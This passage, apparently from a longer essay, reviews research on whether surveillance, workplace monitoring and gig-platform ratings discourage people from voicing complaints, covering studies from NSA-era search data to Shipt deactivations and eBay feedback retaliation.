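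If this is right, surveillance could leave the number of comments unchanged while shifting them towards whatever people think is popular. An overseer who only counted reports would miss the shift. But 255 people is a small sample for such a complicated pattern, and Stoycheff asked participants about surveillance after showing them the notice, which might have changed their answers. Participants also only said how they would respond to a fictional post.

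### When the penalty is real

The danger was much clearer in Hong Kong than it had been with the NSA, which nobody had reason to think was punishing people for reading an encyclopedia. A national security law that took effect on 30 June 2020 criminalised "seditious" and "secessionist" speech in broad terms. Within six months, the police had arrested at least 100 people under it, at least 24 of them on speech-related charges.

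Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, checked whether archived tweets from 2019 were still online in 2022. Hong Kong users whose accounts were still public had deleted 34.1 per cent of the tweets, compared with 15.0 per cent in a random sample of users who gave a location. Hong Kong users were also about a third more likely to have made their accounts private, but barely more likely to have deleted their accounts.

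Hong Kong's deletion rate stands out less when compared with other cities. The rate was 28.6 per cent in New York and 27.9 per cent in Tokyo, which means that much of the gap between Hong Kong and the random sample is not specific to Hong Kong. In Taipei it was 33.9 per cent. Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users may have been cautious too, since the law also covers speech abroad and some of them travel to China. That is possible, but people in Taipei and Hong Kong may simply delete more tweets. The 2022 check also cannot show whether a tweet disappeared before or after the law.

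Their second test followed 1,500 Hong Kong users, with about 7 million tweets, from January 2019 to the middle of 2022. Tweets on politically sensitive subjects rose until the law and then declined steadily as a share of the total, while tweets about subjects such as food, travel and art stayed level. General boredom with Twitter is therefore an unlikely explanation, but users may have lost interest in politics after the 2019 protests, and Wang and Mayer say they did not isolate other causes. However, their sample left out anyone who had deleted or hidden an account by August 2022, and these may have been the most frightened users.

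Copyright notices are a milder threat, but they are automated and name a particular person. Software searches Twitter for possible infringements and sends legal demands to remove the posts. *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2020) examines 9,818 accounts and 5,171,111 tweets to see what people did after these demands. In a later version, Matias and colleagues (2023) report that accounts sent fewer tweets on average and that a daily increase in public tweets turned into a decline. According to notes from a talk, published on Joho the Blog as *Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions*, the decline continued throughout the 42 days studied. Matias suggested fear and awareness of surveillance as possible reasons.

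Accounts receive notices at different times, so a single news event cannot easily explain the drop in posting afterwards. But people are more likely to receive a notice when they are posting a lot. If notices tend to arrive near a peak of activity, posting will fall afterwards even if nobody is afraid. Comparing these accounts with equally active ones that received no notice would help to separate the effect of fear from an ordinary decline.

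### From data collection to self-censorship

Büchi and colleagues proposed a model of what happens between learning about surveillance and saying less. They were concerned with dataveillance, which is automated monitoring and analysis of digital traces, aimed at nobody in particular. Their model has four steps:

1. Something makes a person more aware that systems are collecting their data.
2. The person thinks it more likely that what they write or search for will have bad consequences.
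3. Their attitude to doing it becomes less favourable.
4. They intend to do it less.

The steps come from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which people's attitudes shape their intentions, which lead to action. Büchi and colleagues also expected each new data scandal to renew people's sense of being watched, so that a society's normal level of free communication falls over time.

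Marthews and Tucker's results fit the second step, because searches fell most for the terms that raters thought most likely to get someone in trouble. But the raters were not the people whose searches fell, so this is not a direct test. Stoycheff's null result counts against a simple version of the model, in which a reminder of surveillance is enough to quieten people on average. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to follow the same people through a scandal and repeatedly measure their awareness, expectations and behaviour. Testing the prediction about society would require data from several scandals, and the studies of June 2013 cover only one.

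### The sceptics' case

The effects may be small. In May 2014 *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". It described an early version of the Google study as showing a slight fall in the United States and none elsewhere. The 2015 version found a fall abroad too. The size of the overall fall is also unclear. Marthews and Tucker put it at roughly 10 per cent, Penney cites their working paper for a figure of 5 per cent, and a drop of 2 points from an average of 13 would be about 15 per cent. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody outside the company can say how many searches were lost.

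Some scholars also expect any effect to fade as people get used to surveillance. The Google figures do not show this happening during 2013, since the fall in searches abroad was if anything larger over the whole year than in the first five weeks. Wikipedia's figures support this view better. The Hamas article had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, a year after the leaks. There was war in Gaza in both months. The increase shows that strong interest in a subject can outweigh readers' fear, but it does not prove that the fear had gone, because the second war was longer.

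Surveys often report larger effects, but they rely on what people say about themselves. When the writers' organisation PEN surveyed its American members in late 2013, 28 per cent of those who replied said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. Writers who had censored themselves may have been more likely to reply. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney asked internet users how they would respond to four hypothetical threats. *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?*, his 2017 summary in Slate, reports that many would be less likely to write about certain things or share their own work if they knew the government was watching. People can easily overestimate how cautious they would be. Even the reactions they report can be modest. When Penney asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid his terrorism topics under surveillance, the average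 answer was 2.62 out of 5, below the middle of the scale.

Publication bias could make the evidence look stronger than it is, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones. Marthews and Tucker wrote that it "seemed very possible that we would see no effect", as quoted in Vice, and far fewer people would have heard about their study if they had seen none. Researchers can also try several analyses and emphasize the one that shows an effect. Confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, gives some protection against this, and Matias and colleagues describe their analysis as confirmatory.

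Surveillance might even provoke people to speak. Krueger (2005) found in a 2003 survey that people who held minority opinions and believed the government was monitoring them online took part in online politics more than others did. The survey can't establish whether the belief or the participation came first, and activists have more reason to suspect that they are being watched. But in Stoycheff's experiment, which randomly assigned people to see the notice, those who thought the majority agreed with them spoke up more.

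### What carries over to scores

Being scored may affect people's behavior more than NSA surveillance did. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker discuss why people might ignore mass surveillance but react to a police car at the roadside, which suggests that somebody is interested in them personally. A score is also about one person, and it can change that person's pay or shifts. In this respect, the copyright notices are a closer comparison than the leaks. Hong Kong shows what may happen when people can see others being punished.

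The bigger problem is that none of these researchers counted complaints to the body doing the watching. Someone who looks up "dirty bomb" is not trying to tell the NSA anything. Wang and Mayer counted tweets on sensitive subjects without separating criticism of the authorities from praise. Matias and colleagues counted tweets of every kind, but the number of people who contested a notice would have been a better measure of complaints.

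Complaining also differs from reading in its risks and benefits. A reader who avoids Wikipedia can look the subject up in a library, but a warehouse worker who tells only friends about the trailers has not told the manager. A worker also has to give a name, or enough detail for the manager to guess it, whereas most readers expect nobody to notice them. Workplace research can test the effect of monitoring on complaints more directly, because the employer who monitors people is often also the one who needs their reports.

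## Workplace monitoring and speaking up

About two-thirds of American workers say their employers monitor them electronically, according to a nationally representative survey of 1,273 workers from July 2024 (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*). The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) still used this figure.

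| What workers say happens all or some of the time | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Any electronic monitoring | 68.5% |
| Monitoring of work phones, tablets or computers | 52.1% of those who regularly use them |
| Cameras | 44.6% |
| Productivity monitoring | 36.8% |
| Location monitoring | 26.6% |
| Software assigns their schedules | 33.9% |
| Software assigns their tasks | 32.4% |

The survey measures whether workers believe they are monitored. Employers often don't have to disclose monitoring, so some workers will have missed it and others will have wrongly assumed it. The survey is therefore a rough guide to how much monitoring software employers have installed, but a better one to how many people might hold back from speaking up, since people respond to the monitoring they think is there.

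Scoring is harder to count, and the evidence on it is mostly descriptive. The National Employment Law Project, an American advocacy group, says in its summary *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (2025) that employers use monitoring and automated decisions to set pay, assign staff, evaluate performance and discipline people, and that wronged workers often have no recourse. In an appendix to the same report, Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) describe tools that flag infractions a human manager would probably have missed and add up minor ones to justify discipline. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says that many employers are open about their tools but that others rank and score employees in ways they cannot see.

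A long list of small infractions can make complaining riskier for a worker, even if no score counts complaints. If a warehouse's scanners have logged eleven late returns from breaks, a manager who resents the worker's hazard report can punish the worker and cite the late returns. The worker will struggle to prove the real reason, and so will anyone who investigates later.

In October 2026, soon after California passed its first laws limiting such tools, a coalition of research and labour groups published *Bossware Comes to California*. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, describes the coalition's evidence as the first-hand experience of 25 workers in industries including health care, warehousing, software and cleaning. Twenty-five accounts can show what some workers face, but not how common it is. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the groups, told Lansing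 about workers who had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to speak to about it.

Hertel-Fernandez also asked workers why their organisations used the technology. The most common answer was to protect health and safety, at 42 per cent. Thirty-one per cent thought it was for discipline, and 18 per cent thought it was to discourage workers from discussing problems at work. Of those who strongly agreed that it was meant to discourage discussion, 67 per cent said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 14 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

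Injuries followed a similar pattern. After adjustment for the kind of worker and workplace, 9.6 per cent of people whose employers monitored their productivity all the time reported an injury in the past year, compared with 5.2 per cent of people with no such monitoring. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the injuries. Whatever the cause, an overseer needs hazard reports more where injuries are more common, and workers in those places also have the most reason to think that someone is tracking them.

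### Speaking up to one's own managers

Researchers studied speaking up directly by surveying 100 employees of German publishing and travel companies. They expected digital change to make employees keener to learn, and keener learners to tell their managers more, unless the employees felt watched. Participants rated how much digitisation had changed their company, how much they sought out chances to learn, and how much they felt they were "constantly being watched" through technology, each on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how often they gave managers their opinions about the company, their team and their own job.

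The analysis amounts to two equations:

L = a₁D + a₂S + a₃(D × S) + other factors

V = bL + cD + other factors

The researchers estimated how digital change affects speaking up by way of people's interest in learning. Each extra point of feeling watched reduced this indirect effect by about 0.05 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). That figure is the product of two estimates: each extra point of feeling watched lowered the effect of digital change on interest in learning by 0.15, and each extra point of interest in learning went with a 0.30-point rise in speaking up. Among people who felt relatively unwatched, one standard deviation below the average, the indirect effect was 0.11 (0.04 to 0.21). Among those one standard deviation above the average, it was −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.07), which is indistinguishable from zero.

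Even the larger effect is modest. A one-point rise in digital change went with a rise of about a tenth of a point in speaking up, on a five-point scale. The sample is small and selective. The researchers chose 2,294 companies to telephone and sent survey links to 721 employees who had expressed interest, of whom 181 finished. They then left out everyone in an executive role. They measured surveillance with a single question. Each person answered everything at one sitting, so it is unclear what causes what. For example, someone who already dislikes a job might learn less, speak up less and feel more watched.

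The model also leaves out fear. Its second equation has no term for S, so feeling watched can affect speaking up only by reducing the wish to learn. This doesn't account for a worker who knows what is wrong with the trailers but keeps quiet to protect next month's shifts. The survey question about giving opinions covered harmless suggestions as well as complaints, so the results support the idea that heavily monitored employees volunteer fewer opinions but don't show that they are hiding faults.

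### Criticism that costs nothing

Experiments seem to show the opposite. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people criticised monitoring more when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, was doing it.

| Participants | Task and measure | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 adults online | Recalled real monitoring of both kinds; wish to resist it, 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 |
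| 157 students | Thought up ideas on a video call; share who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 117 people at a university | The same task with closer controls; share who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 814 adults online | Imagined a call-centre job with evaluation of their calls; intention to quit, 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 |

In the two video-call experiments, groups first invented themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly watched their work. The feed was an account that Schlund and Zitek had created. After three minutes, every group got a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Participants then worked alone on attractions for the park, and afterward could comment on the study. Those who believed an algorithm was watching produced fewer ideas of their own, an average of 6.1 against 8.4 in the first experiment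 and 6.2 against 7.7 in the second.

In the first video-call experiment, the assistant joined the call and spoke the message, while the feed was present throughout and showed it as text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the second experiment by showing both groups only a name and the same kind of text. The gap in criticism narrowed from 24 percentage points to 12. The fourth experiment is weaker evidence of resistance because its difference in intentions to quit was not statistically significant at the usual level.

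These results may be compatible with the German survey because criticism in the experiments carried no penalty. The students took part for course credit or a gift card and gave their comments to researchers after the monitoring had finished. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, people who face no punishment say everything they want to say. On this reading, Schlund and Zitek measured how much people wanted to complain, while employees in the German survey reported what they told managers who had power over them. Both effects could easily occur together, in which case an employer who installed monitoring software would have more dissatisfied staff and hear from fewer of them.

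The explanation is plausible, but these studies cannot confirm it because they differ in much more than the penalty. The German participants varied in how closely they felt watched, whereas Schlund and Zitek's participants were all under surveillance and only the watcher differed. Their experiments therefore do not show whether either group would have said more with nobody watching. The students were also criticising the monitoring itself, a much narrower subject than everything that could be wrong with a company.

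Politeness may also explain part of the gap. Complaining about a research assistant could get that person into trouble, a concern that doesn't apply to an automated feed. If so, there was a small social penalty, but only for criticising the human. Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people monitored by the algorithm also rated their own autonomy lower, which doesn't involve criticising anyone. In the second video-call experiment, the ratings were 3.9 out of 7 under the algorithm and 4.6 under the human.

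A proper test would randomly assign people to be scored or not, and vary whether their comments went to the scorer or to an outsider. If the penalty explanation is right, scoring should increase criticism sent to the outsider and reduce criticism sent to the scorer. Schlund and Zitek call for research in organisations that meaningfully reward and punish behaviour.

### Why people sometimes prefer software

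*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports results that look like the reverse of Schlund and Zitek's. In five experiments with 3,499 people, participants were more willing to accept tracking by an algorithm than tracking that involved a person. When 117 students had to choose an app to track their performance on a test, 79 per cent chose the version run by an algorithm. In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers that differed only in who analysed the data from a badge that recorded their social interactions. They rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 out of 7 when an algorithm analysed the data and 2.66 when a human analyst did.

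Raveendhran and Fast's explanation is that people expect a human observer to judge them. The business students expected to worry less about judgment and have more freedom at the company with the algorithm. Neither job was attractive to them, though, since they rated both below the midpoint of the scale. When a follow-up study added a company with no monitoring, people preferred that one.

The designs differ in ways that could matter. Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants imagined a system they had not yet encountered, and in several experiments the system was there to help them. The test app, for instance, supposedly raised scores by 65 per cent. In Schlund and Zitek's video calls, the supposed algorithm interrupted people to tell them they were doing badly.

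The purpose of the monitoring explains some of the disagreement. When Schlund and Zitek told people in the imaginary call centre that the analysis of their calls was for their own development, the algorithm no longer did worse than the human. But purpose doesn't explain all of it. Raveendhran and Fast told some of 1,101 employed adults that the company would use the data for decisions about staff, and they still accepted the algorithm more readily than a human (2.91 against 2.59). Schlund and Zitek's call-centre participants were also imagining an evaluation, but they expected less autonomy under the algorithm. People may trust software to count their conversations but not to judge a sales call, though neither team tested this.

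Accepting a system is different from keeping quiet about it. In Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment, 1,063 adults imagined a job with no monitoring, monitoring by an algorithm, or monitoring by a human analyst, either a colleague or a stranger. With no monitoring, 82 per cent liked their situation, compared with 47 per cent when monitored by an algorithm and about 41 per cent when monitored by either kind of human.

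Raveendhran and Fast then asked the people who disliked being monitored what they would do. Intentions to quit were lowest in the algorithm group, at 3.96 out of 7, compared with 4.29 for monitoring by a stranger and 4.63 for a colleague. The wish to seek change did not differ significantly between the three groups. In Hirschman's terms, people in the algorithm group were less inclined to exit but wanted voice about as much as the others. A company that replaced human observers with software might see fewer resignations and conclude that employees no longer objected, even though those who did still wanted change.

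### Improvements that workers hide

Monitoring can also keep good ideas from reaching an overseer. In 2012 the management researcher Ethan Bernstein published a study of a large mobile-phone factory in China, where managers could see the production lines clearly across an open floor. Bernstein placed students on the lines as ordinary workers. They found that their colleagues had worked out faster, unapproved ways of assembling the phones, and that everyone went back to the official procedure when a manager came near. This was easier than explaining the new methods, which took time and might cause trouble. Raveendhran and Fast list this concealment among the ways employees resist tracking.

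Bernstein then ran a field experiment, hanging curtains around a few randomly chosen lines and comparing their output with that of the others. Over the following months, the curtained lines produced roughly 10 to 15 per cent more defect-free phones. The curtains let workers use their own methods openly among themselves and try new ones.

Bernstein's experiment is stronger evidence than a survey because it changed the working conditions of real employees and measured their output. However, it covered only a few lines in one factory, and the curtain blocked people's view without stopping the factory from counting the phones. For anyone designing a score, this suggests that measuring a team's results can do less harm than watching how each person gets them. The curtain did not by itself restore the lost feedback. Managers saw that output had risen, but they still had to find out why from workers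 who had been hiding the reason.

### What employers want from monitoring

Employers have reasons for monitoring workers other than silencing them. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the psychologist Cornelius König says that managers may hope to identify their best performers, increase efficiency or improve safety. Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, checks whether cashiers say please and thank you, and also reports when a soda fountain is running low. Sensors on hospital badges can remind staff to wash their hands, one of several protective uses that Hertel-Fernandez describes. Unionised workers in Hertel-Fernandez's survey were more likely than others to report monitoring (85 per cent against 64 per cent), but also far more likely to say that it was for health and safety, perhaps because unions bargain over how employers may use it.

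Monitoring workers does not appear to improve their performance overall. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher, led a 2022 meta-analysis of studies covering more than 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces, including call centres, offices and police patrols. As Scientific American reports, it showed no correlation between levels of monitoring and performance, while every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. Workers who understood how and why their employers were monitoring them thought it fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs than workers who got little explanation.

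An average effect of zero can hide the fact that some monitoring tools help and others do harm. A 2020 study described in Scientific American found that electronic monitoring made truck drivers less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash. An Australian mining company nearly eliminated fatigue-related accidents with headbands that track brainwaves. On Upwork, a freelancing website, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 per cent when they were allowed to turn off the monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall when they were told that the choice was a reward for good work.

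The mining headbands show that a sensor can sometimes replace a report. A driver who is falling asleep may not notice or may not want to admit it, and with a headband the mine doesn't have to rely on the driver to say so. But no sensor at the warehouse detects trailers that need four people, so if monitoring makes workers less willing to mention them, the company loses that information. Because monitoring brings no average gain in performance, an employer needs some specific benefit, such as fewer accidents, to justify that risk.

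### Predicting and tracking union activity

Some employers have monitored workers to find out whether they were organising. A union campaign is a complaint that many workers make together, so it should be safer for each of them than speaking alone. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, told ABC News that she had helped with an effort to form a union and had spoken up in the hope that others would join in, but that this "didn't really pan out". She says that her employer ended her employment after she took medical leave. Her account does not establish the reason, but colleagues may draw their own conclusions from the order of events.

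*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. The clearest case of prediction comes from internal Amazon documents that Business Insider obtained in 2020. Amazon used a "heatmap" to rank stores in its grocery chain, Whole Foods, by their risk of unionising. The inputs included staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations recorded by the federal regulator.

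Calls to human resources can be complaints, and regulators often learn of violations from workers. The heatmap therefore used signs of problems in a store as signs that its staff might organise. An overseer could use the same data to decide which stores most needed help. Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon might instead replace workers faster in high-risk stores, or fix their grievances and then undo the changes once the risk had passed, but they do not document either response.

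Amazon's heatmap scored whole stores, so it would not have singled out anyone who called human resources. It could still give workers a reason to discourage one another from calling, if they knew about it and expected calls to hurt the store. Few workers probably knew about it before the leak, so it more likely helped Amazon act early against a union than frightened anyone into silence.

Documents from the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that oversees union elections, show that Starbucks's media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union. Amazon has reportedly monitored employees' private Facebook groups and used cameras and management software to keep suspected organisers apart from their colleagues. Keeping workers apart silences them without any penalty, because it stops them from learning that others have the same complaint.

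When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike, the university first planned to have academic advisers and administrators report who was not working. After protests, it instead required people to confirm in a weekly online form that they had done their jobs, or lose their pay. Reiber and colleagues point out that a sympathetic supervisor might have "forgotten" to report a striker. The form removed that discretion and gave the university weekly figures on the strike for every department. The university once sent an email naming people who had not filled it in.

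These cases show what employers have done, but not how often they do it. Reiber and colleagues picked campaigns in which technology was already known to have played a part, and they disclose that Reiber helped to organise the one at Boston University. They also deliberately left employers' statements out of their search. Starbucks, for example, denies that it closed stores because of the union, though the labour board found that it had closed 23 for that reason. Hertel-Fernandez cites broader evidence from surveys of union organisers, who reported that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 per cent of union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32 per cent between 2016 and 2021.

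Tracking does not always stop workers from organizing. The Starbucks union spread largely through social media, where the company could see it, and came to represent about 550 stores. Workers had found each other before the company could isolate them. According to one news report in the collection, this was possible because the stores lacked constant electronic monitoring.

### Records that can support a complaint

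Monitoring can produce evidence that helps the person complaining. Hertel-Fernandez gives the example of location trackers with panic buttons, which hotels issue to housekeepers in case a guest harasses or attacks them. The device brings help, and a record of when and where the housekeeper pressed the button could later support her account against the guest's. Scanner logs from the warehouse could also show that two people regularly need three hours for a trailer scheduled for one hour. A hazard report with those figures would be much harder to dismiss as grumbling.

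Employers usually hold the records and decide who sees them, so a manager can look up a worker's late breaks far more easily than a worker can look up unloading times. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) describes how some workers respond by collecting their own data to hold employers and customers to account. Keeping such records takes skill and time, and workers caught resisting surveillance risk discipline or dismissal.

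Sum and colleagues also read 200 posts about workplace surveillance from Reddit, an online forum, and interviewed ten workers and managers. Workers often responded to monitoring in ways that would never reach an overseer as a complaint, such as commiserating with each other, fooling the software, deliberately working slowly or quitting. On Reddit, people told strangers in detail what was wrong with the monitoring because they could do so anonymously. One criticism was that ranking everyone against the average leads people to sacrifice safety for speed.

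Pooling records can reduce the effort for each person and make it harder to single anyone out. Workers for Shipt, an American delivery company, shared their wage data through a calculator that the researchers Calacci and Pentland built with worker groups. They could then compare what the company was paying them, which no one could have done with data from a single account.

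## Ratings and account removal in gig work

Shipt's customers largely determine which orders its workers can choose from. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes how Shipt averages each worker's 50 most recent ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, and offers the best-paid orders to the workers with the highest averages, while the others choose from what is left.

Shipt is a gig platform, a company that hands out jobs one at a time through an app, usually to people it treats as independent contractors. Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy group, studied seven such companies in the United States. It interviewed 95 workers between 2021 and 2023, surveyed 127 in Texas and read the companies' policies.

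### From stars to earnings

The platforms differ in detail, but most of them follow similar steps:

1. The app logs which jobs a worker accepts, declines and cancels and how long each one takes, then asks the customer for a rating.
2. Software condenses the log into a few running figures, such as an average rating, an acceptance rate and the share of jobs finished on time.
3. It ranks workers by these figures or checks them against the targets for a reward tier.
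4. Workers who rank high enough, or reach the tier, get the first choice of jobs.

| Platform | What the worker needs | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shipt | A high average over the last 50 ratings, and punctual deliveries | The best-paid orders |
| Instacart, top tier | A rating of 4.7 and 200 orders in three months | First access to orders at nearby stores |
| DoorDash, top tier (pilot scheme) | A rating of 4.7, 70% of offers accepted, 95% of orders completed and 100 deliveries in 30 days | First access to the highest-paying orders |
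| Amazon Flex | Few late arrivals, late cancellations or missing parcels, as drivers understand it | First pick of delivery shifts |

When workers compete on rank, one or two ratings can matter a great deal. Elizabeth S., who shopped for Shipt in Michigan, received two four-star ratings in September 2023. Shipt leaves out each worker's lowest rating, so if her other 48 were fives, her average was still about 4.98. She told Human Rights Watch that she usually made $200 on a Sunday but now made less than $150. Shipt rejected her appeal against one of the ratings. This is one worker's account, and orders can also fall because fewer people are shopping, but the *Los Angeles Times* and ABC News separately found that two low ratings could cost Instacart workers hundreds of dollars. At the time, Instacart ranked workers much as Shipt does. It relaxed the system in May 2022.

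Customers also mark workers down for things the workers can't control. Isabel H., in Houston, got one star because the shop had run out of much of the order. The customer had a bad experience, and somebody could have used the report to restock the shelves, but Shipt's formula treated the rating as a measure of Isabel's work.

Acceptance rates also interfere with the feedback workers give when they turn down a job, which is how the platform learns that the pay was too low or the trip too long. A worker who has declined 30 of the last 100 offers and wants to stay in DoorDash's top tier has a reason to take the next one, however bad it is. Mae D., in Oregon, accepted a 60-mile round trip for $10 because she was working towards a $600 bonus for 250 deliveries and knew she would miss it if she was picky. DoorDash tries to predict which offers each worker will accept, and Uber also uses past behaviour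 to match drivers with riders. Columbia University researchers cited by Human Rights Watch worry that such systems could learn the lowest pay each person will take. If they did, Mae's acceptance would count as evidence that $10 was enough. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they set offers this way.

### Losing the account

Deactivation is a platform's temporary or permanent removal of a worker's or customer's account. Platforms remove workers for reasons ranging from theft and violence to late deliveries, frequent cancellations and low ratings. Workers removed for lesser faults can often get their accounts back by taking a course. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) puts Uber's cut-off at an average of about 4.6 stars, so a driver just above it can lose the job because of one customer's low rating.

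Of the 127 workers in the Texas survey, 65 were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of those 40, fewer than 20 people, reported that the platform had eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. Recruiters looked for participants online and where people were working, so they were less likely to reach workers whom a platform had permanently removed, which would raise the share who had been cleared. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved in ending a Flex driver's account, and the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires this of platforms in general.

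To appeal, a worker usually writes through the app or emails support staff, who have little authority to reverse the decision. A third of the deactivated workers in Texas received no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal. Lucy M. appealed after Favor, a Texas delivery company, accused her of failing to complete a delivery. She sent in photographs and location data to show that she had completed it. Favor restored her account a week later, but she had lost a week's pay from her only job and fallen behind on her rent.

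In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C. that more than 10 per cent of her deliveries had been late, while her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She decided not to appeal because she thought it would be easier to take the required course on punctuality than to argue. Shipt deactivated her anyway, claiming that she hadn't finished the course, and she had to take it twice more. In the company's records, taking the first course would have looked like accepting that the warning was correct, so whoever was responsible for the lateness figure had one less reason to check it.

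Human Rights Watch did not ask whether fear of deactivation had stopped anyone from complaining, so the survey shows that workers have a motive for silence but not how often they act on it. A more direct hint comes from academics Human Rights Watch consulted before the survey, who had already surveyed platform workers. They warned that many workers were reluctant to take part because they feared retaliation and distrusted outsiders. People who hesitate to answer a university's questionnaire are unlikely to be more candid with the company's own support line.

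These problems extend beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) says that companies in many countries use algorithms to suspend workers, often without effective recourse. Gig work is also spreading beyond taxis and food delivery. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (2026) lists care, domestic work and data labelling among the jobs now available through apps.

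### Guessing at a hidden formula

Shipt's workers at least knew that low ratings hurt them. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), the management researcher Hatim Rahman used more than three years of interviews, records and observation to study freelancers whose platform scored them by a formula it did not disclose. The platform had introduced the formula to distinguish between freelancers whose ratings had become too similar. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had recently dropped. Rahman uses "invisible cage" to mean a form of control in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or when those criteria will change.

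The freelancers had to take the score seriously because it affected which clients and projects they could reach. A freelancer in this position cannot rule out that disputing a client's payment or reporting a fault to the platform will lower the score, so avoiding both is a sensible precaution. Rahman studied how freelancers responded to the score but did not count the complaints they withheld.

In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 crowdworkers in Europe, who do small paid tasks online, three times. Those who felt more closely watched by algorithms had less trust, thought their treatment less fair and worried more about privacy. These judgements influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

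The loss of trust and fairness was greater among workers who thought the data left out the circumstances of their work, as Isabel's rating left out the empty shelves. The same belief weakened the link between surveillance and privacy concerns, perhaps because data without context seems less revealing. Surveying people three times gives a better idea of what came first than the one-off German survey of employees did. But van Zoonen and colleagues measured intentions, and workers can resist surveillance without telling the platform what is wrong with it.

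### Retaliation between buyers and sellers

Customers may also have a reason to keep quiet, because on many platforms the person they criticise can rate them in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined this on eBay, whose feedback system they helped to redesign. Their main data covered about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could see the buyer's rating before replying.

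When an eBay buyer left a negative rating, the seller gave one back 46.8 per cent of the time. In spring 2007 eBay added a second form, on which buyers could score sellers from 1 to 5 without the seller being able to trace the score. When buyers gave the lowest score on this form but a positive rating in public, sellers responded with a negative rating only 0.4 per cent of the time. A bad transaction can annoy both sides, so not every negative reply was revenge, but the timing suggests that many were. Sellers' negative ratings typically came within a day of a negative one from the buyer, but about three days after a positive one. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) gives a lower figure for eBay, with sellers answering just over 20 per cent of negative reviews with a negative review of their own.

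Retaliation nevertheless occurred in less than 1.2 per cent of the transactions in which both sides left a rating. Bolton and colleagues argue that it was rare because buyers took care not to provoke it. Buyers in the United States and Germany rated fewer than 2 per cent of their transactions as anything but positive, while an earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent. Some buyers criticised the seller only on the second form, and about 15 per cent of those who gave the lowest score there still left a positive rating in public.

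Other sites hid both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. On eBay's Brazilian site, which worked roughly this way, buyers were dissatisfied in 18.7 per cent of their ratings, though differences in Brazil's postal service and trading habits may also have contributed. When RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, began hiding ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings of each other fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The average rating barely changed, which is hard to explain if fear had been holding back many bad ratings.

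Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 192 students, in which sellers chose the quality of what they delivered. When buyers could add a score that sellers couldn't see, the market produced 27 per cent more value than under eBay's old rules, because buyers could identify the good sellers and sellers had more reason to deliver good quality. Hiding both ratings until each side had finished produced 16 per cent more, but this difference could have been due to chance.

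The best test of fear in a real market comes from Airbnb. Before 2014, it published each review immediately, so a host could read a guest's criticism before reviewing the guest. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) compared this with a system that hid each review until both sides had submitted one. If only one side wrote a review, Airbnb released it two weeks after checkout, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*.

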